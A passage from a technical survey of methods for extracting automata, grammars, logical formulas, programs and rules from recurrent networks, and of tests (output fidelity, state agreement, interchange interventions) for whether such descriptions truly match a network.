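These matrices are symmetric, so it doesn't matter here whether strings label the rows or the columns. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ gives the update for each symbol:

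$$A_a = H_a H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = H_b H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The state starts at (0, 1), and the output is its first entry. On aab, the state goes through (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 2), so the output is 1, which is correct. These two matrices reproduce an ideal counter for strings of any length, though they don't check that the a's come before the b's.

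A trained network's outputs don't fit such a pattern exactly, so the rows of a larger table will usually all be independent. Spectral learning therefore uses a singular value decomposition to rank the independent directions in the table by size, and keeps only the largest ones. In a talk on the history of extraction, Weiss (2021) credits Ayache and colleagues with applying the method to recurrent networks in 2018.

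Other methods extend L* to numerical outputs. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav) extracts automata from networks that predict the next symbol. The table holds conditional probabilities, and rows count as equal if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a probability of 0.58 matches both 0.50 and 0.66, but those two don't match each other, so the result depends partly on how the method groups the rows.

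*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* returns to using hidden states in the equivalence query, applying regression to them to decide which strings to try first as counterexamples.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) extends the spectral method to transformers by way of recurrent networks. It proves that a recurrent network with running totals can compute the self-attention of a decoder-only transformer exactly, then applies spectral learning to that network to obtain an approximate weighted automaton. It also provides a test of whether the automaton matches the original model, but the guarantee covers only a restricted kind of transformer.

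*Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (2025) extracts register automata, which can store a data value and compare it with later ones in the sequence. Like random testing, the method needs only the network's outputs.

### Grammars and tree automata

Nested structures such as parentheses need a different extension. A context-free grammar describes balanced parentheses of any depth with two rules: a balanced string is either empty or a pair of parentheses around a balanced string, followed by another balanced string.

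One way to obtain such a grammar is to look for a pattern in the automata that L* proposes. For balanced parentheses, each proposed automaton adds another level of nesting to the previous one. Weiss's talk lists a method by Yellin and Weiss that turns these repeated patterns into the rules of a grammar.

Another way is to learn from trees instead of strings. Each opening parenthesis becomes a node with two branches, one for what is inside the pair and one for the closing parenthesis and whatever follows it. An empty string becomes a leaf. A tree automaton starts at the leaves and gives each node a state that depends on its branches:

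| Node | States of its branches | State of the node |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | none | balanced |
| Closing parenthesis | balanced | closed |
| Opening parenthesis | balanced inside, closed after | balanced |

The automaton accepts a tree if its top node is in the "balanced" state. For (()), the inner pair becomes balanced first, then the outer pair. Two states, plus a rejecting state for trees that fit none of these rows, are enough for any depth.

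Benoît Barbot and colleagues introduced VPL* in 2021. It learns tree automata from recurrent networks with an extension of L*, and it searches through the network's hidden states to find counterexamples. It then converts the final automaton into a grammar. The method covers languages in which each symbol always opens a level of nesting, always closes one, or always does neither.

VPL* marks every badly nested string as rejected without running the network, so it can't detect any that the network accepts. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) run the network on those strings too. They also replace the search with random testing on trees, using the sample-size formula above, so the method works on any network that accepts or rejects strings.

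They checked the method on 15 artificial languages that contain only well-nested strings, and none of its 24,228 badly nested test strings was accepted. They then tried it on a transformer trained to recognize balanced parentheses. (They did not test a recurrent network.)

| Method | Badly nested strings tried | Accepted by the transformer | States in the tree automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" without asking | 78 | 33 | 2 |
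| Answers from the network | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

Da Silva and Yovine got the figures in the first row by running the 78 strings through the transformer separately, without passing the answers to the learner. Both methods produced a grammar that matched balanced parentheses on well-nested strings. The transformer accepted 79 percent of the badly nested strings in the longer run, so someone who read only the first grammar would wrongly conclude that it had learned its task. That percentage does not estimate the transformer's overall error rate, because the learner chose those strings partly in response to earlier answers.

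## Rules as phrases, temporal logic and programs

An automaton with hundreds of states can match a network closely but be almost unreadable. Researchers have also tried to describe recurrent networks with lists of phrases, logical formulas, short programs and ranges of input values. These descriptions are usually easier to read than a large automaton, but they work only for certain networks or inputs.

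### Splitting an LSTM's output among its words

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, extracted phrases from LSTMs that classify text. For each class $i$, such an LSTM computes $\exp(W_i h_T)$ from its final hidden state, where $W_i$ is a row of output weights. It then divides by the total over all classes to get a probability. Murdoch and Szlam write this number as a product with one factor per word:

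$$\exp(W_i h_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{i,j}, \qquad \beta_{i,j} = \exp\big(W_i\,(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big)$$

The product is exact because the cell state starts at 0 and the differences add up to $\tanh c_T$. A factor above 1 favours the class, and a factor below 1 counts against it.

This score credits a word with everything that happens to the cell state at its step, including the erasure of what earlier words put there. A second score corrects for this. It takes the content that each word adds and multiplies it by all the later forget gates, which gives the amount left at the end:

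$$e_j = f_T \odot \dots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

These amounts add up to $c_T$. Replacing $c_j$ in the first formula with $e_1 + \dots + e_j$ gives new factors with the same product.

As an example, a toy LSTM with one unit processes the review "dull but charming". Its output gate is about 1 at the last word, and its weight for the positive class is 1. "Dull" brings the cell state to −0.8. At "but", the forget gate is 0.25 and nothing is added to the cell state. At "charming", the forget gate is about 1 and 0.9 is added.

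| Word | Cell state afterwards | Left at the end | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.515 | 0.821 |
| but | −0.2 | 0 | 1.595 | 1 |
| charming | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.229 | 2.229 |
| Product | | | 1.83 | 1.83 |

"But" looks positive under the first score and neutral under the second. The neutral score keeps it out of the list of positive phrases but also hides its effect. If "but" had erased nothing, the product would have been 1.10 instead of 1.83.

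### Classifying by the first matching phrase

Murdoch and Szlam take as phrases any runs of consecutive words that each score above 1.1 for some class. They average each phrase's contribution to each class over all its occurrences, then rank the phrases by the ratio of one average to the other. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the top phrases included "worst customer service ever" and "hidden gem".

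The rules assign a new document the class of the first phrase on this list that appears in it. For WikiMovies, a set of questions about films, the patterns instead end at a possible answer, as in "written by" followed by a name.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column uses an older kind of score, based on how sensitive the training error is to each word.

| Test data | LSTM | Rules, second score | Rules, first score | Rules, sensitivity |
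|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies questions | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

Murdoch and Szlam published their rules' accuracy but not their fidelity, meaning how often the rules agree with the LSTM. The two can differ by at most the LSTM's error rate, so the rules based on the second score agreed with the LSTM on between 81.8 and 91.2 percent of Yelp reviews and between 63.5 and 88.9 percent of film sentences.

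The rules fail when the rest of a sentence outweighs the matching phrase. The LSTM correctly labelled "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" as negative, but the rules matched "gets the job done" and classified it as positive. They also classified a review as negative because it described the film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess".

If an LSTM keeps a running total, as Brenner and Koppe's film-review network did, a rule list that stops at the first match can identify words that matter but can't reproduce how the network combines them.

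### Formulas in temporal logic

Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, describe a network that accepts or rejects strings with a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). This logic adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next symbol |
| F p | p is true at this symbol or a later one |
| G p | p is true at this symbol and all later ones |
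| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true until then |

For example, G(a → X b) means "every a is immediately followed by a b". The string abcab satisfies this formula, but abca does not, because nothing follows its last a.

The method, LEXR, also takes a query, which is another formula that picks out the strings of interest. The formula it returns should be true for exactly the strings that satisfy the query and that the network accepts. If a network accepts exactly the strings that contain an a, and the query is F b ("contains a b"), the right answer is "F a and F b".

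LEXR finds the formula by trial and error. A learner proposes the smallest formula that fits all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for a string on which the proposal is wrong. A search for the network that accepts strings containing an a, with no restriction from the query, could go like this:

| Proposal | Meaning | Counterexample | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | Reject everything | ca | accept |
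| c | Starts with c | cc | reject |
| X a | Second symbol is a | bba | accept |
| F a | Contains an a | none found | |

To find the smallest formula that fits the examples, the learner encodes whether any formula of size $n$ fits them as constraints on true-or-false variables. It then runs a SAT solver, a program that checks whether such constraints can all be satisfied, for different values of $n$. A formula's size is its number of different subformulas, so F a has size 2.

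LEXR's verifier uses the same random tests and sample sizes as Mayr and Yovine's method for automata, so the formula it returns has the same statistical guarantee if LEXR stops by itself. But if no formula comes close enough to the network, the search may never stop, and a formula taken at the time limit does not have this guarantee.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe fewer languages than finite automata can. For example, no LTL formula can describe parity for strings of every length.

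### How the formulas compare with automata

Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on three-layer LSTMs and compared it with Mayr and Yovine's method, adapted to handle queries. They allowed 400 seconds per search and repeated each search 250 times. The fidelity figures in the table measure how closely each description matches the network's answers restricted to the query.

| Network accepts | Query | Formula size | Formula fidelity | Automaton states | Automaton fidelity |
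|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a | none | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Contains a | contains b | 5.0 | 100% | 27.3 | 98.5% |
| Contains ab | none | 5.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Contains ab | contains c | 6.9 | 56.9% | 43.7 | 99.0% |

In the last row, LTL can express the answer with a formula of size 8, but the search ran out of time before reaching it. LEXR can therefore fail even when a short formula exists.

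Some of the automaton results look wrong. When the query is "false", no string satisfies it, so the correct automaton has one state and rejects everything. L* should produce this automaton immediately for any network. It did so in 0.28 seconds for the "contains ab" network, but for the "contains a" network the automata averaged 81 states and 44.7 percent fidelity. The most likely explanation is an error in the comparison code, which may also have made other automata too large.

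LEXR also did less well on balanced parentheses than the totals suggest. It reached 100 percent fidelity on nine of twelve queries, but six of those answers were "false" and the other three covered only strings without parentheses. The remaining three queries, which allowed balanced pairs, all timed out with fidelity of about 54 percent.

The formulas were more useful for finding faults. Ghosh and Neider trained one network on the rule G(a → X b), and it made no errors on its test set. LEXR returned a different formula, which says that every a is followed by zero or more c's and then a b. The verifier had found a long string containing acb that the network wrongly accepted.

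Another network recognized email addresses with 99.97 percent accuracy on about 3,800 random strings, yet it accepted some addresses that started with a digit, which the task forbids. LEXR's formula for these cases required a dot five places after the first symbol. The formula showed that something was wrong, but it described the errors less accurately than the automata, which had more than 100 states on average.

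### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, wrote a program called MIPS that converts a recurrent network into Python code. Unlike LEXR, it looks inside the network. It works in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test output right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Look for whole numbers or bits encoded in the hidden states.
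4. Find a short formula for each update and put the formulas into a Python loop.

The second step relies on the fact that many sets of weights give the same outputs. Suppose the update is $Wh + Vx$ and the output depends on $Uh$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $h$ with $Ah$ if we also make the changes

$$W \to A W A^{-1}, \qquad V \to A V, \qquad U \to U A^{-1}$$

MIPS chooses $A$ so that the units interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

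The third step replaces the hidden states with a code. If the hidden states lie on a regular grid, MIPS treats them as whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden states form $2^b$ clusters, MIPS treats them as $b$ bits. It tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

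With this code, a table gives the next state for each state and input, as in a finite automaton. MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce the table. For parity, it found a program that implements the two-state parity automaton by storing one bit and XORing it with each new bit.

For adding two binary numbers, it found the method taught in school. The program keeps an output bit and a carry bit. If $c$ and $d$ are the next digits and $b$ is the carry, the output is $b \oplus c \oplus d$ (the XOR of all three), and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Adding 3 and 1, with the lowest digits first, gives 4:

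| Digits of 3 and 1 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that this program is correct for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network.

Simplifying the weights can make the code much easier to understand. Without this step, MIPS wrote updates such as "−b + c + 190" for a network that adds the last five inputs. With it, each of five variables passed its value to the next, and the output was their sum. Both programs give the same outputs.

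### Why MIPS failed on 30 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding numbers, finding the most common digit and checking parentheses. They left out tasks that no network had learned perfectly. MIPS solved 32, meaning that the program it produced was always right on the test data. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

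Sorting the published results by the method MIPS used for the formulas shows where it worked:

| Method | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Search through other formulas | 27 | 5 |
| No suitable method | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the successes were linear tasks, such as recalling an earlier number or adding recent ones. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorts the grid of hidden states, so the table contains a few wrong numbers. A person might still see the pattern, but the formula search requires an exact match. Other networks, such as the one that finds the most common digit, store information in continuous values and have no grid.

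The limits of the search may explain some other failures. It tries formulas of at most six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainders and absolute values. MIPS failed to find a program for the largest number so far, although a network with one hidden unit had learned the task. The larger of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{a + b + |a - b|}{2}$$

This is too long for the search and needs division, which the search doesn't include. When the search fails, MIPS inserts a placeholder formula and still prints a program, which is wrong.

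A program that passes MIPS's tests can also differ from its network on lists longer than the 10 or 20 numbers used in those tests. If a network multiplied its memory by 0.999 at every step, MIPS would round that factor to 1. Over 1,000 steps, the network would lose 63 percent of a stored number, while the program would keep all of it.

### Interval rules for one prediction at a time

Parity programs and LTL formulas apply to strings of symbols, whereas a heart recording is a series of real numbers. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) explain classifiers' predictions on such series with rules that give a range of values at certain time steps. They tested the method on 43 datasets. Their networks use ConvLSTM layers, which are LSTM layers with convolution in place of matrix multiplication.

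The method starts from one series and the network's prediction for it. It uses SHAP or LIME to score how much each time step contributed to the prediction. It keeps the time steps with the highest scores, changes their values at random many times, and runs the network on each altered series. It then gives each of these time steps a range of values in which the prediction stayed the same. These ranges form the rule, and a series satisfies it if its values at those time steps all fall within their ranges.

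Coverage and confidence measure how well a rule generalizes. Coverage is the share of test series that satisfy the rule. Confidence is the share of those series that the network puts in the same class as the original, so it measures fidelity only where the rule applies.

For one recording from ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, Mozolewski and colleagues compared these rules with one from Anchor, an older method that searches for a short rule directly:

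| Source of the rule | Conditions | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| SHAP scores | 14 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| LIME scores | 36 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The perfect confidence scores mean very little. ECG200 has 200 recordings, a quarter of which were used for testing, so a coverage of 0.02 is one recording out of 50. That is the recording the rule came from, so the rule necessarily matches the network there. Anchor's rule covers ten recordings and matches the network on nine.

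Results over all the datasets were better. In his March 2026 slides, *Beyond Heatmaps*, Mozolewski reports a median confidence of 94 percent for rules from SHAP and 87 percent for both LIME and Anchor. Combining rules from different tools and removing less useful conditions also gave 94 percent, with a median of six conditions and 12 percent coverage (the share of series to which a rule applies).

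These figures may be somewhat too high because Mozolewski and colleagues (2025) used the test series to choose the method's settings as well as to measure the results. The comparison between tools is also uncertain because none of the three ran on more than about two-thirds of the datasets.

Each interval rule is estimated from random samples around a single series, so it can fail for series that satisfy it, whereas the rules read from ReLU regions hold exactly throughout their region. An interval rule also refers to fixed time steps, so the same heartbeat recorded slightly later might no longer satisfy it. An LTL formula can avoid this by using "eventually" instead of a fixed position.

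A collection of these rules doesn't automatically describe the whole network, because rules from different predictions can overlap and contradict each other on new data. Mozolewski's slides describe another method, Open-Box, which combines the rules into one set and settles conflicts, for instance by choosing the rule with the highest confidence. On 37 datasets, the combined rules applied to 99 percent of new cases and were right on 90 percent of those. But these tests mostly used decision-tree ensembles and feedforward networks, so they don't show how well Open-Box would describe a recurrent network.

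## Testing whether a description matches the network

Researchers score most automata, formulas and programs extracted from networks only on fidelity, which measures how often their outputs match the network's. This is the weakest test available. A stricter test compares the description's states with the network's hidden states at every step. The strictest test changes the hidden state in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts.

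### Agreement in output

A network that has learned the first Tomita language perfectly accepts a string only if every symbol is a 1. Of the 1,024 bit strings of length 10, it accepts one. A rule that always rejects agrees with the network on the other 1,023, a fidelity of 99.9 percent. At length 200, no realistic number of random strings would reveal that the rule is wrong.

Researchers have still used random strings. Marzouk, for instance, measures how well an automaton approximates its network on strings drawn uniformly at random. A simple fix is to balance the sample so that half of the strings belong to the language, as Wang and colleagues did for the fifth Tomita language. The always-reject rule then scores 50 percent. But other bad rules still score well, because a random rejected string usually looks nothing like an accepted one. The table gives the fidelity of three rules in percent.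 In the near-miss tests, half of the strings are all 1s and the other half have exactly one 0, in a random position.

| Rule for accepting a string | Every string of length 10 | Balanced, length 10 | Near misses, length 10 | Near misses, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 99.9 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| At most two 0s | 94.6 | 97.3 | 50 | 50 |
| First ten symbols are all 1s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |

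The rule that allows two 0s does well on the balanced sample because few random strings contain so few 0s. The rule that checks only the first ten symbols makes no errors on strings of length 10. Longer strings hardly help to expose its flaw unless they are also near misses, since it still scores 99.95 percent on a balanced random sample of length 20.

To see how much this matters for trained networks, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *MLRegTest*, built test sets for 1,800 regular languages. Their short strings have 20 to 29 symbols, like the training strings, and their long ones have 31 to 50. The near misses come in pairs that differ by one edit, with one string in the language and the other outside it. These are the average accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 50:

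| Network | Short, random | Long, random | Short, near misses | Long, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 94.8 | 85.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
| LSTM | 94.7 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| GRU | 97.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 84.6 |

Van der Poel and colleagues compared networks with languages, but each of these accuracies is also the fidelity of the correct automaton for the language as a description of the network. That automaton classifies every string correctly, so it agrees with the network exactly as often as the network is right. For the LSTMs, the correct automata would seem to be good descriptions when tested on short random strings and poor ones when tested on long near misses.

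*MLRegTest* needs each language's automaton to generate its near misses. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) uses a more general method. It draws half of its candidate negative strings at random, makes the other half by randomly editing strings from the language, and then discards any candidates that belong to the language.

Near misses test the edge of the language the network was supposed to learn, but the network's errors may lie elsewhere. Query learning, including the method of Weiss and colleagues, searches directly for disagreements between the description and the network, though it can still miss some.

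A single disagreement proves that a description isn't equal to the network, but agreement on any number of inputs doesn't show how the network gets its answers. For example, one parity network might store a single bit and flip it at every 1, while another counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even. Fidelity can't distinguish these networks because they give the same answers.

### Agreement in inner states

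Let $f$ be a function that assigns each hidden state to a state of the automaton. Write $R(x, h)$ for the network's update and $\delta(q, x)$ for the automaton's table. The two match step by step if

$$f(R(x, h)) = \delta(f(h), x)$$

for every symbol $x$ and every hidden state $h$ that the network can reach. On the left, the network takes a step and $f$ translates the result. On the right, $f$ translates first and the automaton takes the step.

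In the hand-built parity network, $f$ sends (0, 0) and (2, 1) to "even" and (1, 0) to "odd". From (1, 0), reading a 1 takes the network to (2, 1), which translates to "even". Translating (1, 0) first gives "odd", and reading a 1 then takes the automaton to "even", so both orders give the same result. They also agree for the other five combinations of hidden state and symbol.

Suppose $f$ also maps the initial hidden state to the automaton's start state, and the network's output at each hidden state is the same as the automaton's output at the matching state. Then, by induction, the network and the automaton agree on strings of every length. Checking single steps therefore supports a much stronger conclusion than any sample of outputs can.

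The condition must hold at every reachable hidden state, and a trained network may have a huge number of them. It holds automatically if the automaton merges only identical hidden states, since these produce the same results when given the same later inputs. Van Rossem and Saxe merged hidden states that were only very close, so the condition holds only approximately. Researchers therefore usually measure how often it holds on recorded runs.

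A small error rate per step can add up to a large one. Suppose the condition fails at 1 percent of steps. If the errors are independent and never cancel, the share of runs that are still correct after 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Keeping 95 percent of runs correct for 100 steps would require an error rate of about one step in 2,000.

Real errors may break both assumptions. For parity, a second error undoes the first, so about 57 percent of runs would end in the right state, though that is little better than guessing. In the language that forbids three 0s in a row, reading a 1 resets the count of 0s, which can correct an earlier mistake. The errors might also all fall in the same 1 percent of runs, leaving the other 99 percent perfect. A score per step should therefore come with a score for whole runs.

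In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for such a function in about 500 recurrent networks, each trained on a different random language. The smallest automaton for each language had at most 14 states. For each network, they recorded the hidden states and trained a classifier to predict from each one which state the automaton would be in after reading the same symbols.

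The study reported two scores for its classifiers. Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the classifier predicts the right automaton state. Transitional accuracy is the share at which its predictions for consecutive steps follow the automaton's transition rule. Both are needed because a classifier can have high decoding accuracy without preserving the transitions.

Decoding accuracy was not very high, and it fell as the automata got larger. More flexible classifiers did no better than linear ones, which suggests that the limited accuracy wasn't simply due to weak classifiers. Michalenko and colleagues then merged the automaton's states into "superstates", each time choosing the pair whose merger raised decoding accuracy most. A few mergers were usually enough to reach 90 percent accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined two states that both stood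 for a run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the address.

They conclude that the networks had learned a coarser version of the automaton. But a coarser version can't fully describe a network that makes no errors. In a smallest automaton, any two states give different answers after some continuation, so a network that treated two of them as one would misclassify some string. Either these networks made such errors, perhaps on strings too rare to affect the test results, or the classifiers missed a difference that was present in the networks.

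Merging states always makes classification easier, and with one superstate left, accuracy is 100 percent. Michalenko and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their mergers with random ones, which were less accurate. Yet even 90 percent accuracy is low for a description that has to run by itself. Under the same assumptions as before, if it made an error at 10 percent of steps, only 12 percent of runs would still be correct after 20 symbols.

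A deeper limit of decoding is that a network may hold information it never uses. For example, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read a number of items and then produce the same number of responses. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units clearly tracked the count. But when they copied both units' values from one run into another, the network behaved according to the new count only 39.9 percent of the time.

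### Swapping activations between runs

Copying values like this is called an interchange intervention, and it tests whether a part of the hidden state does the job that the description gives it. For parity it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base prefix, such as 100, which is odd.
2. Run it separately on a donor prefix, such as 110, which is even.
3. Replace some of the hidden units' values in the base run with those from the donor run.
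4. Continue the base run on a suffix, such as 010.

Without the swap, the base run reads 100010 and should answer "even". After the swap, if the swapped units carry the parity, the network should continue from "even", read one more 1 and answer "odd". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses such swaps to assess whether a simpler model has the same causal structure as a network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the description give the same output. If the base and donor are always the same input, this score becomes ordinary agreement in output, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out.

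Copying state from a donor run into another run of a recurrent network is informative only if it leaves part of the network's memory unchanged. In a simple recurrent network, the hidden state is the entire memory, so replacing all of it makes the run continue as the donor run would have. The same is true of replacing both the hidden and cell states of an LSTM.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare 30 GRUs trained on parity. Each had six hidden units and classified every six-bit string correctly. The base prefix, donor prefix and suffix each had three bits, giving 512 possible contexts, so the paper could calculate the success rate of every set of units exactly. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

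Identical outputs therefore don't show which parts of a network carry the answer. The networks may still use the same algorithm, since all 30 could be tracking one bit of parity and spreading it over different numbers of units.

The size of the smallest set also depends on the threshold. During training, one network's smallest set went from four units to three because its best set of three rose just past 90 percent. This threshold is lenient because in half of the contexts the two prefixes have the same parity, so the swap shouldn't change the answer. A set of units can therefore pass while failing in almost a fifth of the contexts where the answer should change.

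### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues could check all 512 contexts, but for most networks, researchers can only test a sample. The same paper shows which claims about a network's inner workings a finite experiment can establish, and how many trials that takes.

Suppose the claim is that some set of three units carries the parity more than 90 percent of the time. Let $\theta$ be the network's true mechanism and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of possible mechanisms for which the claim is false or borderline. An experimenter can choose among several interventions and spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on intervention $a$, whose results follow the distribution $P^a_\theta$. The key quantity is

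$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an average trial gives for one distribution over another. The formula identifies the mix of interventions that best separates the truth from the false alternative hardest to distinguish from it.

If $D^*$ is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim reliably. If it is positive, a procedure that asserts false claims with probability at most $\alpha$, and is sure to assert this one eventually, needs on average at least

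$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For example, let $\alpha$ be 5 percent and suppose we test just one set of units. If its true success rate is 95 percent, $D^*$ is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 swaps. If the true rate is 91 percent, $D^*$ is 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. In He and colleagues' tests of such claims, the actual cost was between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

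He and colleagues built an example where $D^*$ is 0, using a recurrent network and a feedforward chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input at a certain delay. An experimenter who only sets inputs and reads outputs at that delay could never tell them apart. But recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

Finding one set of three units that is enough proves that three can suffice, but proving that three is the minimum requires ruling out every smaller set.

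Basing a claim directly on a sample is risky because the best of many candidate sets tends to look better in the sample than it is. In tests on small language models, He and colleagues found that claims based on estimates from 100 prompts were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was 16 percent. Their own procedure made no such error in 3,600 tests on the language models.

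Any such result applies only to the kind of inputs tested. For example, swaps on six-bit strings can't show that the same two units encode parity in 600-bit strings.

### Mappings that fit almost anything

Swapping individual units can miss a variable that the network spreads over many units. The usual remedy, distributed alignment search, rotates the hidden state first, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

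$$h' = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{donor}}\big]$$

The matrix $Q$ is the rotation, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1s for the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to make as many swaps as possible succeed, and the result is tested on a separate set of swaps.

Grant and colleagues applied this to GRUs and to the concatenated hidden and cell states of LSTMs. When the items and responses were different symbols, a program with one count, which rises during reading and falls during responding, fitted the networks better than a program with two separate counts. The count didn't behave quite like an integer in a computer program, because swaps in the GRUs failed more often for larger numbers.

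When the items and the responses were the same symbol, rotations fitted the GRUs poorly. Grant and colleagues then allowed $Q$ to be any of a broader class of invertible linear maps. Swaps now succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, but they did so for both programs. One count is just the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can construct either version from the other. A high score therefore couldn't identify the program. (A further program they tried reached only 72.2 percent on one version of the task and 89.4 percent on the other, so not everything passed.)

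This is a mild case of a general objection. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if the mapping can be any invertible function. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for every possible output, each layer has a hidden state that produces it. The mapping can then work as a lookup table, performing the algorithm's computation itself instead of revealing it in the network. The swapped coordinates identify the base and the donor, and the mapping sends these coordinates to a hidden state that gives the output the algorithm predicts.

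If a network merges the hidden states of different strings exactly, no mapping can recover the differences between those strings. The hand-built parity network, for example, ends every string at one of three points, so no mapping could recover the string's first bit from its final hidden state. But trained networks seldom merge their hidden states exactly.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such mappings in practice. They tested language models with random weights, which could not work out which of two people receives something in a sentence. With flexible mappings, swaps on this task still succeeded 100 percent of the time.

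One reply, allowing only rotations or linear maps, seems too strict for some recurrent networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, studied by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction in the hidden state and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. A linear map can't separate two positions that share a direction, so a test limited to these maps would miss variables that the networks use.

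It is also too lenient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female, and no other part of the model uses it. The unit is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", while the coordinate that controls the verb is −0.5 for both, so the model writes "is". If we then swap the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates from "the woman" into "the man", the state moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses it that way.

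Comparing ordinary outputs would show that the description in this example is false, because the unaltered model also writes "is" after "the woman". It would not detect a false description that predicts the right outputs. The same paper found spurious features of this kind in trained models using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, in tests on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

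Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues had earlier warned that swaps can work through directions that have no effect in normal use, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a problem. The reply seems right if the aim is only to control the network, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out what the network does without interference.

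*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* responds differently to the 2025 theorem. It compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any program. The paper accepts the loose definition but denies that every implementation explains something. A useful description should also predict what the network does on new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that.

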